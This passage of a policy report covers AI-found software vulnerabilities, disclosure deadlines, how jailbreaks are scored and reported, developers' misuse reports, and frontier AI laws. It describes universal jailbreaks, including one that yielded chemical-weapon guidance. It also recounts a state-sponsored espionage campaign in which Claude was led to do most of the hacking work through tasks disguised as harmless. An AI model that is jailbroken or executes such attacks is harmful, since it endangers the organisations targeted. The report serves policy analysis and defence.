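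OSS Scanner sends its findings without human review, which saves time for Anthropic's reviewers but not for maintainers. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the new deadlines do not cover those findings, and Anthropic has not said which deadline does. Free models can draft a patch quickly, but someone who knows the program must check that it doesn't break anything. Paying maintainers, or people they trust to sort reports, would address the shortage more directly than credits do.

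### Strain on the public catalogues

Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw, the program's users need to find out. Many organisations rely on tools that compare their software with public records such as the CVE catalogue, so a fix without a record is easy to miss. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices on the site where many open-source projects keep their code. These counts can overlap because one flaw can have both, and some maintainers released fixes without either.

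More findings also mean more chances for confusion. At least four findings on Anthropic's list have two CVE numbers each. One, in the operating system FreeBSD, combines two flaws, so two numbers make sense. For the others, a hospital technician might have to work out whether the two entries describe one problem or two.

MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the catalogue for the US government, also faced a funding scare in 2025. A June issue of the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the programme became a protected budget line in January. It also describes a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that would formally put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge and create a 15-member board. The amendment would also require the programme to add useful detail to its entries, such as which products a flaw affects.

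ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, now appoints organisations that can issue CVE numbers, according to a July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). This makes the CVE catalogue less dependent on one country's budget, but the American and European sides have to coordinate to avoid issuing different numbers for the same flaw.

### Sharing findings beyond the finder

A flaw in a common component affects every company that uses it. When Project Glasswing began, a partner that found such a flaw with Mythos had to keep the finding inside the programme, but Anthropic changed this in May. According to Quartz (2026), partners may now share findings, tools and code outside the programme at their own discretion, as long as they follow responsible-disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists other companies' security teams, regulators,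 open-source maintainers and the press among the permitted recipients.

Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality. A bank might not want rivals or customers to know what a model had found in its systems. The new terms permit sharing but do not require it, so a partner can still keep quiet about a flaw that would embarrass it. Sharing a finding also does not give outsiders access to the model, so they still depend on what partners choose to pass on.

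The US government has tried to organise sharing on a larger scale. Section 2(d) of President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* explains that the Treasury secretary had 30 days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws, and decide which repairs and patches come first.

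If the government's AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse works, ten companies might avoid scanning the same library and sending its maintainer the same flaw ten times. A water utility could also learn which five of the month's patches it needs most urgently. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations prioritise.

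The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection matters most of the three, because a central list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be highly valuable to a hostile intelligence service. Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by storing only enough detail to spot duplicates and leaving the full reports with the software makers.

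### Duties to tell a government

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, but the EU and China each require some reports. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents. Most of the Act's other requirements, including that manufacturers handle flaws throughout a product's support period, begin on 11 December 2027. Volunteers who maintain free software outside any commercial activity do not count as manufacturers.

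Since September 2021, China has required companies to report a flaw in their own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited it. The rule also generally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix, and it bars them from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker.

If Mythos found the missing length check in a German company's program, the company would have to report the flaw to the EU only if an attacker had used it. A Chinese company would have to report it either way. AI-assisted searching therefore adds few reports under the European duty but potentially a great many under the Chinese one.

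Early reporting can help defenders, because a government that knows about a dangerous flaw can warn hospitals or power companies. It can also help the government's own hackers. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese groups, though the timing alone does not prove that the groups learned of the flaws from the reports. The European duty carries less of this risk, because it covers flaws that attackers already know about and lets the national team delay passing on the information for security reasons. Several public bodies may still learn of a flaw before a patch exists.

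The United States has no equivalent general duty, but its agencies have also found flaws and kept them secret. Under an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, they weigh the benefit of telling the maker against the value of keeping a flaw for espionage. The NSA kept secret a Windows flaw that its hackers exploited with a tool called EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April someone published a stolen copy of the tool, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread through British hospitals and many other organisations. The damage came partly from the NSA's years of silence and partly from users not updating. Because of this history, makers may be reluctant to send unfixed flaws to Gold Eagle while it is unclear whether the NSA could use them.

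### Shorter or longer deadlines?

Google and Anthropic argue for shorter deadlines mainly because flaws no longer stay secret for long. When one model can find a flaw, someone else using another model is increasingly likely to find it too, and that person may be a criminal. A long embargo then protects the attacker as much as the maker, because users do not know they are at risk. Shorter deadlines also reduce the advantage of governments that learn of flaws early. A state that gets a report on day 2 has up to 88 days to use the flaw before publication under a 90-day rule, but only up to 28 under a 30-day rule.

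One argument for longer deadlines is that some flaws take a long time to fix. Some fixes need a change to an internet protocol that hundreds of products use, and some power-plant software can only go offline at planned times. Anthropic will agree on separate timetables for such cases. Google still allows rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. When Google consulted makers, they also worried that a strict deadline would push Google's reports ahead of more dangerous ones from elsewhere, and that makers unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Google responded by shortening the limit in stages, while Anthropic will go from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws in a single step.

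A simple calculation shows where the two sides really disagree. If attackers have a chance r of finding a given secret flaw within a year, their chance of finding it within T days is

1 − (1 − r)^(T/365)

Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of finding a given flaw on their own within a year. Their chance is about 16% over 90 days and 6% over 30, so a maker that fixes the flaw in 30 days instead of 90 reduces the risk by 10 percentage points. But if the maker misses a 30-day deadline, publication reveals an unfixed flaw to every attacker. If every maker would meet a 90-day deadline on the last day, the 30-day deadline results in fewer flaws that attackers know about before they are fixed only if no more than about 11% of makers miss it. If the yearly chance is 5%, the shorter deadline helps only if fewer than 1% miss it.

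Real cases are less stark because publication lets users protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting the hospital's scan program, and most published flaws are never attacked. Mosk's study also found that attackers did not exploit more of the Glasswing partners' flaws within a month of disclosure, even as disclosures increased. However, some makers miss the 90-day deadline as well. The calculation mainly shows that the right deadline depends on how often attackers rediscover flaws and how often makers miss the date. Anthropic says that rediscovery is rising but gives no rate, and its evidence may reflect defenders' models finding the same flaws more than attackers doing so.

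The low number of open-source patches suggests that many volunteers would miss a 30-day limit now, which supports using Google's gradual approach for them. Large software companies have less excuse for needing 90 days, because they have paid staff and can use the same models to write fixes. A finder could reasonably give these companies a shorter deadline than volunteers.

Even a well-chosen deadline starts only when the finder sends a report. Pacing its reports keeps Anthropic from overwhelming maintainers, but it also leaves more findings unreported, and no deadline applies to those. In early November, Anthropic had at least 28,000 unreported candidate flaws that no outside firm had reviewed. Many are surely false alarms or duplicates. But if rediscovery is as likely as Anthropic believes, attackers can find the real ones before Anthropic reports them, just as they can while a maintainer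 works on a patch.

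## How should jailbreaks and misuse of AI models be reported?

Disclosure deadlines suit software because a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and replace them. A jailbreak can't be fixed this way because the model learned which requests to refuse from examples. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that this training only approximates the boundary between what a model should and shouldn't answer. Better examples improve the approximation, but some unusual prompts will still get through. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

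The difficulty of finding jailbreaks also changes quickly. In January 2026, according to CNAS, one of Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results are for different companies' safeguards, so they don't show that robustness declined, but a developer's claim of robustness can go out of date in a few months.

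The same jailbreak technique may work on models from several companies, or on several generations of one company's models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models, found in its *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Because V4-Pro is open-weight, a later fix would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

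When a model runs only on its developer's or partners' computers, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas users of ordinary software may keep running old versions. Publishing a jailbreak after the fix is therefore less risky than publishing a software flaw, provided the jailbreak doesn't also work on another developer's model. But jailbreaks have no public catalogue like CVE to record which models are affected. They also have no agreed severity score, which became a problem in June when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Fable 5 was.

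### Scoring a jailbreak

On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a scheme for scoring jailbreaks that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the scheme was modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A fuller draft from Anthropic defines four criteria.

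| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can already do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
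| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software.

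Suppose a researcher spends two months getting a model to write an exploit for the missing length check in the hospital program. The technique doesn't work on any other flaw, and the researcher tells only the developer. The jailbreak scores zero for breadth and discoverability, and low for ease of weaponisation. If other public models can write the same exploit, the jailbreak also scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0. If none can, its total is still low, but the assessors might raise its level because thousands of hospitals run the program.

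Suppose someone posts a jailbreak on a public forum, and it works on the first try and gets expert-level help with finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through a network. It scores high on every criterion and should reach CJS-4. If the finder had reported it privately, it would score lower on discoverability and might fall below CJS-4, but the score could rise quickly if someone else posted it. A developer would therefore be unwise to delay responding to a universal jailbreak just because it is still secret.

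The capability criterion also makes scores fall as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. Today the same behaviour would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it lets a developer defend a weak safeguard by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic used this kind of argument about Amazon's finding in June. If every developer did the same, they could all rate a dangerous ability as harmless because their competitors' models also provided it.

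Anthropic's criteria don't count how many companies' models a jailbreak affects. Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI models, 0DIN, does count them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3F + 0.3D)

where V is the share of tested companies affected, M is the share of tested models affected, F is how well the technique adapts to different subjects, and D is how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak with full marks for F and D that works on one of five companies and two of ten models scores 6.8. If it works on all of them, it scores 10. An attacker needs only one model, so the extra 3.2 points say little about the harm a single attacker could do. They are more useful for deciding whom to warn.

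CNAS proposes a different set of criteria, including whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. This criterion is a useful addition for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce and grade jailbreaks, so that a developer would not be the final judge of its own product.

Anthropic's draft has probably developed into an industry proposal. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a CVSS-style system that rates capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, and Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum. OpenAI and Meta are also members, so the new proposal could have wider backing, although it would still not be binding.

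### Where researchers can report one

A scoring system is of little use if researchers have nowhere to report a jailbreak. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete reporting routes (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. The table shows the routes they describe.

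| Route | Who can use it | Payment | Can the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Yes | Only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Yes, after agreeing on timing |
| Google's feedback tools | Any user | No | No process for agreeing on timing |
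| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | None offered | No process for agreeing on timing |

Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without its agreement, whereas its cyber channel lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected companies and eventually publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government intervened over Fable 5. Safety may also be a reason, because instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after a developer fixes the jailbreak that produced them. However, that would justify keeping the instructions secret, not the jailbreak's existence or how long the company took to fix it.

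Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so an ordinary disclosure programme is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if Google is right about the fixes, it could acknowledge reports and tell researchers what it has done. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

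Rewards can encourage people to report jailbreaks they might otherwise publish or sell. Criminals already pay for jailbreaks. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes outside research into a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals that was reselling jailbroken access to SpaceXAI's Grok. A bounty won't outbid every criminal, but many researchers also want credit, which they can't get under an indefinite NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish a general account once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret.

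They also want bounties to run all year and developers to publish their scoring rules. A researcher who disagreed with a score could appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders could overrule the expert, but those decisions would be counted in published totals. This addresses a conflict of interest, because a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to rate a jailbreak as minor. It may also prefer not to keep records of serious reports, since people harmed by the model could use those records to argue that the company was negligent.

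### Protecting people who test in good faith

Researchers who try to get harmful answers from a model usually break the developer's terms of use, so the company can close their accounts and might threaten to sue. Many companies offer a safe harbour to people who look for software flaws, promising not to punish good-faith research that follows certain rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes the promises apply to.

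In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to protect them from losing their accounts. The second promise matters because a researcher without an account can't check whether a fix works. It is also harder to keep, since automated monitoring may not be able to tell a researcher from an attacker. The paper suggests letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

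A company's promise to researchers does not bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy covers people who test for security flaws, but it is less clear whether it covers someone who gets a model to give a dangerous answer. A law could settle the question by protecting researchers who test only their own accounts or systems, report promptly and keep dangerous output private. It should not protect anyone who uses a jailbreak to break into other people's systems, such as a hospital's network.

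### Sending reports to one place

A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models now has to approach each company separately, and an NDA with the first may make it unclear whether the researcher can tell the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would check the jailbreak, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and agree on a publication date. Participating companies would fund rewards for researchers. The clearinghouse would also publish how often researchers found jailbreaks in each model and how long the fixes took.

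They follow the example of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC. CERT/CC cannot make developers respond, so the tool depends on their cooperation.

CNAS would give the central role to CAISI and the NSA, which could test a jailbreak on several companies' models and brief the rest of the government. This might have helped in June, when the government had to judge a disputed finding within days. But researchers might be reluctant to send jailbreaks to an intelligence agency, and developers might cooperate less if a report could get their models taken off the market. An independent body seems better placed to receive reports, and CAISI could check the most serious ones. Whoever collects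 unfixed jailbreaks would have to guard them as carefully as Gold Eagle's list of unpatched flaws.

### What developers publish about attackers

Developers also learn about misuse from user accounts and logs, which outsiders cannot see. The best-known public report of such misuse is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

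Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers had pretended to work for a legitimate security company and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude sometimes produced false results, such as passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its output. Anthropic closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

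Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Without them, a hospital could not use the report to check whether this group had attacked it. Outsiders also could not check the attribution or the 80 to 90% figure. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

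There are reasons to leave some details out. Publishing the prompts could help other attackers, and identifying victims could harm them. The group also relied mainly on common hacking tools, so file fingerprints might have matched many legitimate security tests. These reasons apply less to the internet addresses the group used, which would have given imitators little help. Anthropic could have given technical details privately to organisations that defend others, even if it thought a public list was unwise.

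The report was still useful to people deciding how to regulate or monitor AI agents. It showed that attackers were already using agents for much more than advice, and it described how the attackers hid their purpose. In June, Meserole told Congress about the first known malware that called on general-purpose models during an attack to write malicious functions as needed. Public accounts like these help developers and policymakers understand new methods, but defenders checking recent logs need more specific information.

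In June, Anthropic promised to notify US government officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them its threat reports before publication. The promise does not cover private defenders, who would depend on the government or Anthropic to pass on anything useful.

### What developers share with one another

An attacker banned by one company can move to another company's model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the Forum's member companies signed an agreement in March 2025 that lets them warn one another. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (including jailbreaks), threats from people trying to manipulate or break into models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

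By February 2026 the companies had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. A developer can add another company's jailbreaks to its own tests or use them to train a classifier. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes.

The agreement is voluntary and confidential, and the update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks the companies shared or fixes that resulted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a jailbreak reported to OpenAI ever reached Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement, which they could do without revealing any technique. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models are not Forum members and are not part of the agreement. In February,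 the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies.

Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. He would rather improve existing channels than create new ones, because trusted relationships already exist. His argument is reasonable for urgent warnings shared between companies, but less persuasive for independent researchers, who are not party to the agreement.

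The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates voluntary sharing from incident reports that the law may require. It warns against rules under which sharing a warning accidentally triggers a duty to report an incident. Such rules might lead companies to share less. But a voluntary channel gives a company no reason to reveal an embarrassing failure that its competitors have not noticed.

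## What does the law require of frontier developers?

Frontier developers already have to report some serious incidents to the European Union and California, and from 1 January 2027 they will also have to report them to New York. The laws that set these reporting rules also require developers to plan for the worst risks their models could create. Under all three laws, whether a model is covered depends partly on how much computation was used to train it, measured in operations (single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers).

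| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; only those with yearly revenue above $500 million need a safety framework | Similar thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
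| Cyber risk | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks by models; cover the security of unreleased weights | Publish and follow a similar framework |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
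| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The California entries follow the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment brought the law closer to California's, partly by using revenue to decide which developers count as large.

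A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European presumption but not SB 53. Neither threshold measures hacking ability, and a small model can be good at hacking if it learned from a stronger one. The European Commission can also designate models below its threshold. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the state's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the state's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond California.

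These laws also cover developers of open-weight models. In California, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, and the EU's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to those that pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe therefore has the same duties as OpenAI.

### Which cyberattacks the laws cover

The AI Act defines systemic risk in general terms, and the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Under the code, every signatory must assess cyber offence as one of four risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making attacks easier for unskilled people and automating the discovery and use of flaws. A signatory must test its model for such abilities, normally with outside evaluators, and report to the Commission's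 AI Office by the time it releases the model. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers can use their adherence to it to show that they comply with the Act; otherwise, they must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025 but must still comply with the Act.

California's definition is narrower. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or certain other crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition therefore doesn't cover helping a person write an exploit, although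 it does cover expert-level help with making a nerve agent.

Suppose a ransomware gang gets a model to write an exploit for the missing length check in the hospital program, then chooses a chain of hospitals and launches the attack, seriously harming 60 patients. California's definition probably doesn't cover this attack, because people directed it. It would cover the attack if an agent had chosen the hospitals and attacked them by itself. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 fell between these cases, because people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. If a similar campaign did enough damage, a court would have to decide whether such decisions amounted to meaningful oversight.

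The large developers assess attacks directed by humans anyway, as their cyber thresholds show. It is unclear whether California could punish a developer that stopped. The EU has a stronger legal basis for acting, because the Code's definition covers help to human attackers.

The reporting duties differ in a similar way. In California, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Mythos and used them quietly, Anthropic would have no duty under this provision to tell the state. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. This means officials have fewer reports to handle, but they miss reports of near misses, which are often the best warning of what could happen next. By contrast,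 signatories of the European Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but the practical difference depends on when each period starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo from Governor Hochul in which the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that took three weeks to determine this could report on day 24 and still be on time. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which also leaves some room to argue about when the period began.

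### How much the laws bind

SB 53 makes part of a voluntary practice mandatory. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and can now be fined if it doesn't. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments, by default every three months.

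But SB 53 doesn't say where the thresholds should be, and a developer can change them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law limits that freedom a little by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Illinois went further in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring outside audits, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The auditor reviews whether developers comply with their own policies (Associated Press, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it promised to run, but it may not reveal that the company's policies are too weak. New York also considered audits, but the final RAISE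 Act leaves them out (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

For a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The original California bill had a maximum of $10 million. The company would take in $1 million of revenue in less than half an hour. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company publicly found to have misled people about safety might lose customers. But California's fine alone would do little to deter a company from releasing a profitable model.

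New York's attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator share enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Davis Polk. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes that private individuals cannot sue under the act. The hospital's patients would therefore have to rely on older law, such as negligence.

The Commission has powers that none of the three states' laws appears to match. Besides imposing fines, it can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It has had full enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

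### What the US federal government has asked for

Congress has not passed a comparable law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which created the vulnerability clearinghouse, also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can't make a company submit a model for testing unless Congress has already given the president that power. Congress has granted such powers over exports, and the government used them against Anthropic in June.

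The administration kept the review framework confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the president to publish it, objecting to a secret process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. The government has good reason to keep some test methods secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the basic terms, such as which models qualify for review and what happens after a bad result.

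On 29 September the president and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (whose commitments now fall to SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord. In it the companies say they believe each "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, these include monitoring models' abilities and alignment, giving oversight staff enough power, outside evaluation, and review by an independent committee of the board. The president called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

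The Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the Accord with the agreements that the US government negotiates when a foreign investment threatens national security. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Connor Martin, who wrote the article and used to help run the committee that negotiates these agreements, thinks the Accord contains sensible ideas but doesn't meet that standard, because no one can prove that a company has broken a promise about what it "should" do. Martin also doubts that the Accord changes companies' incentives, since they still have to choose between spending money on safety and spending it on making models more capable.

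Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. Companies can change their practices in weeks, while Congress has been at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. A statute that specified this year's tests could also become obsolete.

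On 3 December the administration and the six companies added dates to the promises, which makes some easier to check. The table lists the promises beside the nearest enforceable duties.

| | Voluntary US commitment | Nearest enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Form an internal team by 31 December 2026 | California: follow the internal governance practices in the published framework |
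| Outside scrutiny | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Illinois: an audit of whether the company follows its own policies, under the law signed in July |
| Technical controls | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | EU: assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Government testing | Take part in the review process under the June order | EU: give the Commission access if it decides to evaluate the model |

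The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later. Each company also sets its own "minimum internal standards", so six companies could meet the deadline under different standards.

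The controls are mainly meant to stop models from acting without permission. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after this summer's incidents. The controls do less about criminals who ask a model for an exploit, because the model can supply one without accessing any system in an unexpected way.

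Some of the Accord's commitments could become binding indirectly, but only where companies put them into documents that a state can enforce. If OpenAI wrote its new audit into its California framework, it would have to carry out the audit or risk a fine. A company that falsely claimed to have completed an audit might also break California's rule on misleading statements.

### What a federal law might say

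The main proposals call for more than voluntary promises. OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would build on the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would require large developers to assess cyber and other severe risks, undergo yearly audits and report serious incidents. Those incidents would include unauthorised access to sensitive weights, which would fill the gap in SB 53. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would also need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

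On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The proposals differ most over who may evaluate models, whether the government can block a model, and what happens to state law.

OpenAI wants CAISI to certify the outside organisations that make periodic technical assessments. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator has an incentive to pick a lenient one, and with licensing, the government could revoke the licence of an evaluator that does poor work. But few organisations can test a model like Mythos properly, and a slow licensing process could exclude some of them just when developers need more scrutiny.

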